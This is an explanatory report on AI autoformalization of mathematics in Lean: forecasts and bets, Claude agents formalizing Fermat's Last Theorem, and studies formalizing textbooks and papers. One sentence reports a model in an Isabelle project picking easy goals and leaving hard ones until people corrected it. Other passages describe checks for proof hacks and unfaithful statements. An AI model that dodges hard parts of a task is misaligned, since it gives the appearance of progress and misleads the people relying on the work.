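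Manifold, a site where people trade shares in outcomes, mostly for play money, has a version with a numerical threshold. *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* resolves YES if an AI can formalize at least 75% of the proofs published in 2029 in the mathematics categories of arXiv, the server where most mathematicians post their papers. The market's creator, not Marcus, was to be the judge. When a trader asked what counted as a translation, the creator answered that it must be true to the original and that the AI has to translate the statement too. The market is therefore one of the few public forecasts that address faithfulness.

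No system can meet the 75% rule early, because it covers papers from 2029, which don't exist yet. Many of those papers may already come with Lean code. The rule also counts proofs rather than papers, and a paper usually contains several. If every paper had ten proofs and a system succeeded on a random 75% of proofs, it would finish only 0.75¹⁰ of the papers, or about 6%. In practice, failures cluster in hard papers, so the true share would be higher, and the creator may have meant whole papers. But under the literal rule, AI could meet the threshold without being able to formalize most papers from start to finish.

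The price on Manifold was 70% in September 2024, 82% in April 2025 and 83% in May 2026. It hardly moved in the last of those years, even though AI formalized the sphere-packing theorem and a whole textbook. This lack of movement is probably weak evidence about what traders believed, because a trader who was certain of YES and bought at 83% in May 2026 would gain about 20% in play money by the start of 2030, or 5% a year. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten wrote in 2022 that long-running markets can be inaccurate because nobody wants to lock up money for years. The market also had fewer than a hundred traders, so there were few people to correct a stale price.

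Traders had much lower expectations for the near term. In Manifold's *Will an AI be able to convert recent mathematical results*, they bet on whether an AI could, by 2025, formalize five results published since 2010 with no human input beyond the paper. The AI could use human-written libraries for well-known facts, but not for anything the paper's authors thought worth proving. In September 2024 traders put the chance at 15%, though that same month they thought it likely that three quarters of all new proofs in 2029 would be formalized. One commenter thought the five papers were feasible within the year if an organization seriously trained a large model on formal proofs.

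### The bet that somebody accepted

Musk never took the other side of Marcus's bet, but Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024, did that December. Marcus and Brundage set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Those stakes made sense for Brundage only if he was at least about 91% confident of winning (20,000 divided by 22,000). Both promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the bet decides only who picks the charity.

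The proof task is the last of the ten and repeats the 2022 wording almost exactly. The two men dropped the cooking task because they left out anything that needs a robot. They counted four tasks as pushing the limits of the most proficient humans. Going by the order of the list, those are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and formalizing arbitrary proofs.

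The odds on the whole bet are almost useless as a forecast of formalization. Brundage wins only if AI misses no more than two tasks, and three of the tasks are prize-calibre achievements, so he could lose even if AI does all the others, including formalization. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, while the site's forecasters put formalization before 2030 at 90%. Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus* reproduces a passage in which Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says Brundage "let Gary off too easily", because AI could make a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026, far ahead of most people's expectations, and Marcus could still win.

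A footnote to the bet, which followed a discussion between Davis, who had framed the original challenge, and the mathematician Daniel Litt, substantially changes the proof task. The test now uses only papers that rely on theorems and definitions already in formal libraries, or that can be traced back to those libraries by reading at most N more pages. The published terms list N as "TBA". The AI gets 20 such papers from different areas of mathematics and has to formalize all of them.

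Marcus and Brundage record only that Litt had concerns about the structure of the challenge, but the remedy suggests the problem was that the original test would have measured the state of the formal libraries as much as the AI's ability. In some fields, even a ten-page paper could rest on thousands of pages of earlier work that no library contains. Given two papers that were equally hard to translate, the AI could pass on one and fail on the other because volunteers happened to have formalized the background of the first.

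If N is zero, the footnote limits the test to papers whose prerequisites are already in a library. As N grows, AI has to build more of the background itself, until the test covers any paper. The two men didn't specify N, so it's unclear which ability they are betting on. They also didn't say which libraries count as existing. By the end of 2027, AI may have written enormous libraries, and many more papers would then qualify than in 2024.

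The bet's cost guideline allows about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. If one task means the whole set of 20 papers, that is $50,000 and half a person-week for each paper. At the price per page of the Meta team's textbook, $50,000 would cover 350 pages, so money shouldn't be the obstacle for papers of normal length. But very few mathematicians could spend that much on checking one paper, so AI could complete the task well before formalization was routine.

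The judges, whom both men must agree on, make the final decision on all of this. They are supposed to decide whether a task is technically feasible, and not to count it as a failure just because nobody has tried it. This instruction is hard to reconcile with a test on 20 actual papers, which somebody has to run.

| Version | Deadline | What AI has to formalize | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
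| Marcus, 2022 | 2029 | Arbitrary proofs, with no number given | None |
| Metaculus | Before 2030 | Arbitrary proofs | 95.8%, August 2026 |
| Manifold | End of 2029 | 75% of that year's arXiv mathematics proofs, with their statements | 83%, May 2026 |
| Marcus and Brundage, 2024 | End of 2027 | 20 out of 20 papers close to existing libraries | None for this task alone |

### How hard is 20 out of 20?

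Marcus and Brundage describe the footnote as softening the challenge. It does soften the choice of papers, but the pass mark is severe. Suppose a system can formalize 95% of the eligible papers, and the judges draw 20 at random. If its successes are independent, the chance that it gets all of them is

```
0.95^20 ≈ 0.36
```

or 36%. The same system would clear a 75% rule on those papers with room to spare. A system that succeeds on 90% of papers has a 12% chance of a perfect score, and one that succeeds on 99% has an 82% chance. Even odds require a success rate of 96.6%. A system right at Manifold's threshold of 75% would get all 20 about three times in a thousand.

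Errors in the papers also matter under this rule. If 2% of published papers (an invented figure) had a false main theorem, about a third of random sets of 20 would include at least one such paper. Even a perfect system would fail those tests unless the judges intervened. Manifold's rule allows for many flawed papers.

A company can reach the perfect score much more easily if it can choose which attempt to count. One commenter on Marcus and Brundage's post objected that the bet doesn't mention repeatability and so invites cherry-picking. With five different sets of 20 papers, the 95% system has an 89% chance of a perfect score on at least one set. Retrying individual papers helps even more. With two independent attempts at each paper, the system fails on only one in 400 and has a 95% chance of finishing all 20. Retrying works when Lean rejects the failed attempt, which shows that another is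 needed, but Lean accepts a valid proof of an unfaithful statement, so that error wouldn't prompt a retry.

Manifold's rule is harder than the bet in one way, because it also covers papers far from any library. If 60% of new papers were close to the libraries, and a system formalized 99% of those but only 30% of the rest, its overall rate would be 71% and it would fail on Manifold. It would still have an 82% chance of getting 20 out of 20 in the bet.

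### Markets on Fermat's Last Theorem

A market on one named theorem should be easier to judge. Manifold's *Which theorems will be formally proven in Lean* counts proofs finished by the end of 2028 in any public repository that the Lean community accepts. According to Manifold, the probability for Fermat's Last Theorem was 34% in May 2025, 78% that October and 63% in April 2026. The market still had only 22 traders by then, so one or two people may have caused these swings. Its traders were still more optimistic than Buzzard was in his talk that month.

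A smaller Manifold market, *Will Fermat's last theorem proof be completely formalized in Lean in 2026?*, gave a much lower probability. Its price was 9% in May 2026, with 15 traders, down from 11% in March. Its earlier deadline explains part of the difference, but it also had a stricter rule, which required the complete proof to be merged into Mathlib by December 31.

One trader asked whether a finished proof that everyone accepted might stay outside Mathlib. Buzzard replied that this was "almost certainly what will happen, at least initially". Mathlib's maintainers are stricter about code than he is in his own Fermat project. In his experience, the basic facts from a large formalization often end up in Mathlib, but the main theorem does not. The market's creator agreed that the rule didn't match what the market was meant to measure, but kept it in January 2026 to avoid harming people who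 had already bet.

An AI did finish formalizing the theorem later that year. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof is in the company's own public repository. It is 13 million lines long, almost six times the length of all of Mathlib in April. The market will still resolve NO unless the maintainers merge a complete proof by December 31.

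## How did AI formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days?

Between August 7 and 17, 2026, dozens of copies of Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic later published a day-by-day timeline of the work with excerpts from the copies' reasoning.

### What Buzzard had promised

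Buzzard's project had the more modest aim of reducing the theorem to results known in the 1980s. EPSRC, a British research funder, gave him £1 million for this over five years, until September 2029. In *On the ingredients for Fermat*, a talk about the project, Buzzard said he was not claiming a full formalization within five years. The project's plan, *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, lists some of the older theorems it assumes, including Mazur's theorem about elliptic curves (curves given by certain cubic equations).

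Progress by hand was slow, partly by choice. Buzzard spent most of 2025 working with colleagues to define one space of automorphic forms, a type of function central to the proof, and to show that it is finite-dimensional. He could have assumed this result, which mathematicians had known since the 1960s, but he wanted these objects in Mathlib. He hoped to have a clear plan of the whole reduction by the end of 2026, with a fair amount of formal work still to do.

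### From a written proof to a tree of statements

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also leads a group at Columbia University, set out to test whether Claude could make any progress on the theorem. The agents followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's 1995 exposition of the original proof by Andrew Wiles and Taylor. Buzzard's project follows a more modern route.

The argument is a proof by contradiction. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p. These numbers define an elliptic curve, the Frey curve, with the equation y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). The rest of the proof shows that no such curve can exist:

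1. Mazur's work shows that the curve's points of order p form a structure that does not break into smaller pieces.
2. Wiles's argument, which starts from a theorem of Langlands and Tunnell, shows that the curve is modular, meaning that it corresponds to a highly symmetric function called a modular form.
3. Ribet's theorem then produces a modular form of a much simpler kind, and there are no forms of that kind.

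According to Buzzard's post on Xena, the agents' version of this argument works only for primes 17 and above. That was enough, because other mathematicians had already formalized the theorem for a class of primes that includes every odd prime below 37.

Each of these steps is far too big for one agent to prove in one go, so the agents had to break it into smaller statements, and break those up again, until each was small enough to prove. They did this on Prove2Me, an open platform for formalization built by Peng's group and other researchers.

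Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, describe the main idea, which is to store a theorem's statement separately from its proof. A statement goes onto the platform with `sorry` in place of a proof, and nobody can edit it afterwards. An agent proving a larger theorem may import that statement and use it immediately, even though it is still open. A toy version could look like this:

```
-- first statement, still open
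theorem square_not_neg (x : ℝ) : 0 ≤ x ^ 2 := by sorry

-- second statement, proved from the first
theorem double_product_le (x y : ℝ) :
    2 * x * y ≤ x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 := by
  have h := square_not_neg (x - y)
  nlinarith [h]
```

The proof of the second theorem is complete except that it depends on the first statement, which still has to be proved. Another agent can prove that statement without downloading the second theorem or knowing it exists. Once it does, the platform marks both as proved. Repeating this process produces a tree with Fermat's Last Theorem at the root and unproved statements at the tips, where the agents work.

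### Checking statements before proving them

Nobody can prove a false statement, so having one in the tree can waste all the work that builds on it. So before an agent started on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written.

One mistake from the last evening shows what these checks involved. An agent had approved a lemma whose argument assumed that if r times one map equals r times another, the two maps are equal. This works for ordinary numbers but can fail on an elliptic curve, just as it does on a clock, where doubling 1 o'clock and doubling 7 o'clock both give 2 o'clock. Another agent objected, and about an hour and a half before the whole proof was finished, the first one rechecked the lemma, found the error and decided to post a correction.

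Individual checks could miss errors. On the same morning, a false lemma passed one agent's review before a second agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about in words. But the agents repaired errors quickly. On Day 9, they found a false statement at 10:10 a.m., corrected it, and had proved the entire branch above it by 12:54 p.m.

Prove2Me also lets agents submit a disproof, which is a Lean proof that a statement is false. In an earlier project on the platform, an agent built on a lemma that lacked a boundary condition. A second agent disproved the lemma, and the first replaced it with a corrected version that completed the branch. A disproof is more reliable than one agent's opinion of another's work because Lean checks it.

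### Proving in parallel

To prove a statement, an agent writes Lean code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. Most errors come from the part of Lean that interprets the code, before the kernel checks it. On Day 9, for example, a file failed with "Ambiguous term" errors. The agent worked out that Mathlib uses the name `Gamma` for both a group of matrices and a function, and wrote out the full name. Errors like this make proof writing suitable for automation, because the agent gets a precise error message within minutes and doesn't need a person to tell it whether the proof is right.

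Agents also searched for results that others had already proved. Prove2Me's search covers the plain-language description that accompanies every statement. Reusing earlier proofs sometimes made hard problems easy. On Day 10, an agent took on a step that a colleague had expected to take weeks and finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because one of its own earlier proofs already contained the difficult part.

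The agents' estimates were often too pessimistic. On the morning of Day 5, their shared plan still listed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument, but they finished it that evening. In April, Buzzard had challenged AI developers to formalize Mazur's theorem. The agents took less than a week to prove the case needed for Fermat's Last Theorem.

The pace also increased as the tree grew and the agents had more open statements to work on at once. They had proved about 2,100 theorems by the end of Day 2, over 10,000 by Day 6 and about 30,000 by Day 11. Two of the deepest parts, Ribet's theorem and the core of Wiles's argument, stayed open until the end. At 10 p.m. on August 17 an agent proved the last missing statement, and within seconds the platform marked everything above it as proved, up to Fermat's Last Theorem.

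### Why the first attempts failed

Anthropic says that in its first attempts, the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia lab where Peng and Chen work, adds that the agents duplicated each other's work.

Chen and colleagues explain why the obvious method, having many agents fill in the `sorry`s in a shared set of files, breaks down on large projects. Whenever a lemma changes, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it. Agents editing the same files also interfere with each other, and if a coordinator has to approve and merge every change, the other agents end up waiting.

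With Prove2Me, an agent needed only the statements its own proof used, so it could compile that proof without compiling the proofs below it in the tree. The tree also served as a shared memory. An agent that had lost track of the work could look up what was still open and choose its next task.

The platform, Prove2Me, probably mattered a lot, because the agents had failed by losing track of a huge project, which is the problem a shared tree is designed to solve. But it was not the only difference between the failed attempts and the successful run, although The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* concludes that it was. The successful run also had a new harness, the software that runs the agents and gives them their tools. And it had a head start, because the failed attempts supplied about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate (repetitive code that a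 program generates). That is around 700,000 lines. Nobody has run the same model on the same theorem with and without Prove2Me.

### What it took

The finished proof has about 13 million lines of Lean, or 10.5 million without boilerplate. The agents proved about 30,300 theorems on the platform and used about 29,500 of them, along with some 533,000 small lemmas inside the individual proof files. The model, a general-purpose one that Anthropic had not released, produced about six billion tokens of output. That works out as

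```
6,000,000,000 tokens / 13,000,000 lines   ≈ 460 tokens per line
6,000,000,000 tokens / 29,500 theorems    ≈ 200,000 tokens per theorem
```

A line of Lean usually takes a few dozen tokens at most, so most of the output must have been planning, checking and failed attempts. The average theorem took about 440 lines and 18 of the small lemmas.

The Next Web estimated the cost at $300,000, based on the $50 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for a comparable model. That is about $100 per page of a 3,000-page proof. The estimate is rough because Anthropic doesn't pay its own list prices, and because the figure leaves out the cost of the text the agents read and the computers that ran Lean. Buzzard noted that he had £1 million for five years and wondered whether Anthropic had spent more in eleven days.

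People contributed very little during the run. They wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, which stated the theorem. Peng occasionally set priorities, with instructions such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority", and team members sometimes offered encouragement.

The agents relied on a great deal of earlier human work: Mathlib, a detailed written proof, and 106 files that they adapted from Buzzard's project and from the formalization for smaller primes. The run is therefore strong evidence that AI can formalize a very long known proof almost unaided, but it is not evidence about whether AI can find new proofs.

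### How Anthropic checked the result

When the platform marked the theorem as proved, the agents treated this as provisional. Prove2Me checks each proof separately and assumes that any imported statements are true. In the toy example, somebody could prove the first statement by importing the second. Each proof would pass on its own, but together they would be circular and prove nothing.

The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform. The day after that, it built the whole tree as a single Lean project, which rules out circular proofs. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and Anthropic's build fails unless that list contains exactly the three standard axioms Mathlib uses. One makes equivalent statements equal, one is the axiom of choice, and one lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as the same.

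A joke proof published five days after the announcement shows why the list of axioms matters. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a proof of a few lines that Lean appeared to accept. It used a bug in a function that extracts part of a text. For a very large starting position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, while its compiled version gave the whole text. Together they "proved" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anything follows from a contradiction. The bug was not in the kernel. The proof needed a command that lets Lean use compiled code without checking its results, and this command adds an axiom, so the fake proof's list had a fourth entry and Anthropic's build would have rejected it.

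Checking the axioms doesn't show whether the theorem is the right one, so Anthropic used a program called comparator to confirm that the final statement matched one in a separate file that uses only Mathlib. The program also ran the entire proof through Lean's kernel again. A second kernel, nanoda, which other programmers had written independently in Rust, also accepted the proof.

Checking that the formal statement matched the theorem was unusually easy, because Fermat's Last Theorem is only about whole numbers. Anyone who can read a little Lean can do it in a minute. The statement doesn't mention modular curves or the other objects the agents defined for the proof, so those definitions could be odd or too narrow without changing what the theorem says.

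Buzzard compiled the code and ran comparator himself. He also looked for cheating, according to The Next Web. He had an AI agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and inspected the roughly 100 lines it found, which defined a harmless tactic. He thought it extremely unlikely that the agents had completed the proof with a hack, because the code was clearly developing the mathematics the proof needs. Since two kernels accepted the proof and Buzzard found no cheating, there is little reason to doubt the result.

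### Buzzard's verdict

On Xena, Buzzard congratulated Anthropic and wrote that mathematically the work "tells us essentially nothing". He was already 99.9% sure the proof was right, and most number theorists were completely sure. As far as he could tell, the formalization followed the early literature and added nothing to it.

He was much more excited about what it meant for autoformalization. If a swarm of agents could formalize thousands of pages in eleven days, he expected people to start formalizing new research as they produced it. He hoped this would make refereeing less painful and expose papers that rely on results "known to the experts" but never written down. He also wanted machines to check the Langlands program, the large area of number theory around Fermat's Last Theorem, because he has long worried about incomplete arguments there.

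He also did not think his own project was finished. The run went further than he had promised by proving the 1980s results too. But he had also promised EPSRC that he would add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and write an interactive document in which people could explore the modern proof. He doubted Anthropic would write the document.

Anthropic's code is a poor substitute for either. The company published it without comments because the agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. It also takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. When Anthropic moved it to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair. Ullrich (2026), one of Lean's developers, counted 60,475 files with a median length of 63 lines, compared with 186 in Mathlib. Ullrich thought the difference was probably due to Prove2Me's practice of giving each theorem its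 own file.

Working in isolation made the run fast, but it also bloated the code with repetition. Two weeks later, Anthropic asked Claude to assess the proof. Claude reported that about two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files were word-for-word repeats from other files, and that one basic lemma appeared in over 300 files. Agents could search for theorems on the platform, but the small lemmas inside each other's proofs were much harder to share.

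The theorems in the code are also narrower than their names suggest. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, had AI agents compare parts of the code with the original papers. Some results applied only to Frey curves, and others used different definitions from the papers. None of the differences he investigated revealed a mathematical error. Anthropic warns in its documentation against citing its versions of Ribet's or Mazur's theorems as formalizations of the general results.

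The agents' definitions only had to work for one proof, whereas a definition in Mathlib has to work for everyone who might use it later. This helps explain how the agents got past the missing definitions that Buzzard called a serious bottleneck in April.

Mathlib couldn't add the code quickly even if it were better. It has around 3,000 open proposed changes, according to The Next Web, and its human reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written code because most of what they receive is poor. Claude's assessment suggested that people could write proper library versions of the most useful parts, using the agents' files as a reference. That would save them some of the mathematical planning, but they would still have to design the definitions and get them through review.

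### A smaller run on Vinogradov's theorem

Anthropic's researchers also tried the method on a much smaller budget. Their agents, working entirely through Prove2Me on three personal Claude subscriptions, formalized Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

Chen and colleagues put the price of such a subscription at roughly $200 a month, so the run cost at most about $600 in fees. The computing may have cost Anthropic more, because subscribers pay a flat fee however much the agents compute. Vinogradov's theorem is simple to state, like Fermat's, but its proof is far shorter. Another large project had also succeeded on consumer subscriptions earlier that summer, when six agents on two subscriptions used Prove2Me to formalize a textbook in 13 days, writing 151,000 lines.

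## Is the formalization of research papers routine yet?

Formalizing research papers is not yet routine, although proofs are mostly no longer the obstacle. In studies from 2026, AI systems turned nearly every paper that researchers gave them into Lean code that compiles, usually for a few thousand dollars or less per paper. But the researchers mostly chose the papers, and in the most careful check, the formalizations of seven out of twenty papers contained at least one statement that didn't match the original.

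### Whole textbooks

The first long texts that AI formalized were textbooks, which are easier than papers because they include most of the proofs in full and introduce everything in order. Urban (2026), in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, describes the simplest set-up, a language model run in a loop with a fast proof checker, working through the 241 pages of general topology in James Munkres's textbook. Between December 22, 2025 and January 4, 2026, the model wrote about 130,000 lines for roughly $100 in subscription fees. It used a little-known proof assistant, so it can't have had many examples to copy. Urban concluded that formalization might become "quite easy and ubiquitous in 2026".

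Another team, using the better-known Isabelle, finished all 39 sections of the same material in 24 working days, with 806 results and no gaps. According to *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026), about 83% of the interaction with the model ran automatically. People stepped in mainly to correct recurring problems in the model's behavior, such as picking the easy goals and leaving the hard ones.

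*M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) took more care with the theorem statements. The project converted 479 pages into 153,853 lines of Lean in about three weeks, using a model run through OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The system keeps an edit only if Lean then reports fewer errors or fewer unfinished proofs. It completed all 875 proofs in the evaluation, and experts compared each theorem statement with its source.

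Only 27 of the pages came from research papers, and those were harder. A stripped-down version of the system, given only Lean's error messages, finished at least 95% of the proofs in the textbook samples but only 14% in the sample from papers. The full system, which could also check the remaining goal and change its plan, finished them all.

The other 452 pages covered real and convex analysis. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automatic Textbook Formalization* that Mathlib already has a lot of both. They chose Darij Grinberg's graduate text on algebraic combinatorics, which needs only background that Mathlib has but consists mostly of results that Mathlib lacks. The book has a little over 500 pages, not the 700 that Buzzard mentioned in his talk. Urban had used a single copy of a coding agent, whereas this team at Meta ran about 30,000 agents, all copies of Claude 4.5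 Opus. In one week the agents wrote 130,000 lines and formalized all 340 theorems and definitions that the team had targeted.

The agents worked much like programmers in a company. Some wrote statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs, and others tried to fill in the proofs. A change went into the main version only after one reviewer agent approved the mathematics and another approved the code. Fewer than 3,500 agents had a change accepted, and around half of the input tokens went to agents that never finished because of technical faults and restarts. People adjusted the instructions a handful of times and spot-checked the key statements, but deliberately didn't study the proofs.

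The hardest part of the project was defining the Bender–Knuth involution, a rule for changing the numbers in a table. The definition takes up five pages of the book, and the agents wrote two versions of it, both wrong. They proved the lemmas that happened to be true of a wrong version and left counterexamples to the false ones, but no agent traced the false lemmas back to the definition. The team had to interrupt the run a few times and have separate agents report on what was blocking each remaining target.

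### From textbooks to papers

A paper gives an AI less guidance, because it skips more steps and nobody has broken its argument into small lemmas. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 two recent papers on questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and a list of seven theorems to formalize. Its agents proved all seven in three runs, which cost $189, $257 and $624 and needed no further human help. Aristotle, a commercial system, failed on both papers after tens of hours. Other people had already formalized two of the seven theorems, though the agents had no web access.

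The pipeline of *Beyond the Library* cost more, averaging about $1,950 per paper at metered prices and reaching $4,527 for the most expensive. The researchers actually paid about $1,200 in subscription fees. The pipeline ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.8. Five of its seven papers came from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and two from OpenAI. The pipeline formalized only their main theorems and left out algorithms, including one paper's headline result. Human experts checked the statements.

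This study found a gap in a published proof in a STOC paper by Huy Tuan Pham. The paper derives an important bound with a counting argument that works only if a certain map reaches every element of a set. The system found a counterexample to the lemma that should guarantee this, and verified the counterexample by computer. The proof therefore fails as written, but the theorem may still be true. The system assumed the bound as an axiom and proved everything else. A computer scientist with limited knowledge of Lean was working with it at the time.

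In November 2026, *Paper2Lean* formalized 20 whole papers, all on optimization and between 5 and 43 pages long. All 20 compiled without a `sorry`. The researchers had first used M2F to turn part of a standard textbook into a supporting library, so the core background was already formalized. Formalizing a paper also no longer depends on one company's best model. The system ran on GPT-5.6-Terra, but when the researchers tried the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on three of the papers, it completed every proof too, using 3.4 times as many tokens. *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) likewise finished two papers with both GPT-5.5 and another Chinese model, Kimi-K2.6.

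*ECONCSLIB* (Garg, 2026) describes the closest thing to routine use. It reports 20 fully formalized papers on economics and computation, 14 of them by Garg, who hasn't written any Lean. For the early papers, he watched the agent and stepped in when it got stuck. Once it wrote long workarounds for a division by zero because it had missed that the paper's assumptions rule this out. Later it could work overnight by itself. One paper uses about a week's allowance on a $200-a-month subscription. At metered prices, the first 13 papers and about five unfinished ones came to about $16,000, or around $900 each.

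| Study | Text | Model | Finished | Cost at metered prices | Check of the statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 452 textbook pages, 27 pages from papers | Run through Codex | 875 of 875 proofs | Counted in calls to Lean | Experts, every evaluated statement |
| Gloeckle and colleagues | Textbook of about 500 pages | Claude 4.5 Opus | 340 of 340 targets | About $100,000 | AI, with human spot checks |
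| Zhang and colleagues | 7 theorems from 2 papers | GPT-5.5 | 7 of 7 | $1,070 | AI |
| *Beyond the Library* | Main theorems of 7 papers | Mainly Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 of 7, 5 with extra axioms | $13,681 | Experts |
| *Paper2Lean* | 20 whole papers | GPT-5.6-Terra | 20 of 20 compile | 2.2 billion tokens | Two experts per paper |
| Garg | 24 papers | GPT-5.5 | 20 of 24 | About $16,000 for roughly the first 18 | AI, with few human checks |

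Nearly every success rate in the table is 100%, which is impressive but also what one would expect when researchers choose papers that suit their system. *Paper2Lean* stayed within one specialty and prepared a library for it. Garg mostly formalized his own papers, which he could explain. Only his list includes unfinished papers, and he attributes all four to missing libraries.

### Fifty theorems from the *Annals*

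Buzzard's Annals Challenge is a fairer test, because the people who set the problems weren't trying to solve them. It consists of 50 main results from recent papers in the *Annals of Mathematics*, which his team stated in Lean and left for anyone to prove. The challenge opened on August 17, 2026. By October 2, solvers had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the results, according to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026).

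Solvers proved 80% of the theorems in less than seven weeks, which is a very good result for research at this level. The team had graded how hard each theorem was to state. Solvers proved 28 of the 36 easiest to state, all 11 in the middle group and one of the three hardest. A theorem that is easy to state can have a very hard proof, so it isn't surprising that solvers proved a larger share of the middle group than of the easiest.

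However, the challenge doesn't test translation, because people wrote the formal statements. Solvers could also use unlimited computing, attempts and human help. And the 50 theorems come from the roughly 20% of recent *Annals* papers whose results the team managed to state formally, so the 40 solved theorems correspond to only about 16% of the journal's recent papers. AI may be able to formalize many of the others, but this challenge doesn't test that.

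### Does the code state the right theorem?

For *Paper2Lean*, four optimization specialists compared the Lean statements with the papers, and two of them read each paper. They found a success rate of 95.7% per statement, but the rate per paper was lower, with 13 of the 20 papers free of errors. The other seven had 21 errors in total, although the study's figures for individual papers add up to 24. In the worst paper, 6 of 24 statements were unfaithful.

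So the errors cluster. A paper had about 25 statements on average, and if the errors had fallen at random, only

```
0.957^25 ≈ 0.33
```

or a third of the papers would have come out clean, instead of 65%. This is good news for anyone who needs most papers to be entirely right, but it also means that a low average error rate can hide a few papers that are badly wrong.

One of the unfaithful statements came from a remark that the solution of a certain system converges to a limit whenever a technical property holds. The Lean version assumed the property and then concluded the same property, without mentioning the solution at all. Reduced to its logic, it looks like this:

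```
theorem restates_assumption (P : Prop) (h : P) : P := h
```

An AI checker had approved it.

AI reviewers do catch some errors of this kind. One theorem in *LeanMarathon* gives an upper bound on an infinite sum. Lean gives a series of real numbers the value 0 if it doesn't converge, so the formal version of the bound held automatically for divergent series. The agents noticed this before building a proof on it and added the assumption that the series converges. Their instructions helped by forbidding any agent to judge its own work.

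*Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He et al., 2026) explains why no program can yet do this checking reliably. Any two true theorems are logically equivalent, so a Lean proof that the AI's version of a theorem is equivalent to a hand-written version doesn't show that the two have the same meaning. With enough effort, one could prove in Lean that 1 + 1 = 2 is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. A useful checker has to restrict which steps the proof of equivalence may use. One such checker is right 98% of the time when it reports a match, but it recognizes only 48% of the real matches. It also needs a human-written formal statement for comparison, which a new paper doesn't come with.

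People also make mistakes when they translate mathematics into Lean. Min and colleagues cite a correction of ProofNet, a collection of 371 problems that people had translated, which found mistakes in 118 of them (31.8%). *Paper2Lean*'s 4% error rate compares well with that, though the two rates come from very different material. Formal definitions are hard to read, even for authors. Garg admits that he can't tell from the code whether his library correctly defines Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options.

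### New theorems that come with Lean code

Formal proofs of major new results used to come many years after the original proofs, if at all. For the Kepler conjecture, the gap was 16 years. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's post *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the models found the proof on October 18, and a Lean version existed the next day. The company published both on October 26.

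A month later, on November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported. He released it mainly as a Lean proof, which ran to 17 million lines, four million more than the Fermat proof. Several groups checked it independently, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

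On November 25 a version of 76,000 lines appeared, less than half a percent of the original 17 million. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed both versions with his own computer checks. The original was too long for anyone to read, but this wasn't necessary because Mathlib already had a short formal statement of the hypothesis, so the checkers could be sure which theorem the code proved.

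Some mathematicians now wait for Lean to check a proof before they announce the result. In September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster released three results from his work with Alpöge on the equations of fluid flow, all with Lean proofs. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), he held back a fourth because its Lean check hadn't finished.

These cases are good evidence of how fast formalization can be. They are less useful for judging ordinary papers, because the researchers, unlike a mathematician with a modest lemma, had some of the strongest AI systems and a strong reason to prove to everyone that they were right.

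### What would a year of mathematics cost?

Gloeckle and colleagues put the cost of their textbook at about $200 per page. To turn this into a price for all new mathematics, suppose that 50,000 new mathematics papers appear on arXiv every year, with 25 pages each. Both numbers are round guesses. Then the price is

```
50,000 papers × 25 pages × $200 per page = $250 million a year
```

or $5,000 per paper. This assumes that a page of a paper costs as much as a page of the textbook, that the background is already in a library, and that nobody charges for checking the statements.

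The price per page is uncertain because the logs didn't record how much of the text the agents had already read, and companies charge much less for text that is reread. Without that discount, the textbook would have cost $430,000 and the year of papers more than $1 billion. But the team thinks a better-organized run could do the same work with the same model for a third to a tenth of the estimated price, which would bring the year of papers down to between $25 million and $83 million.

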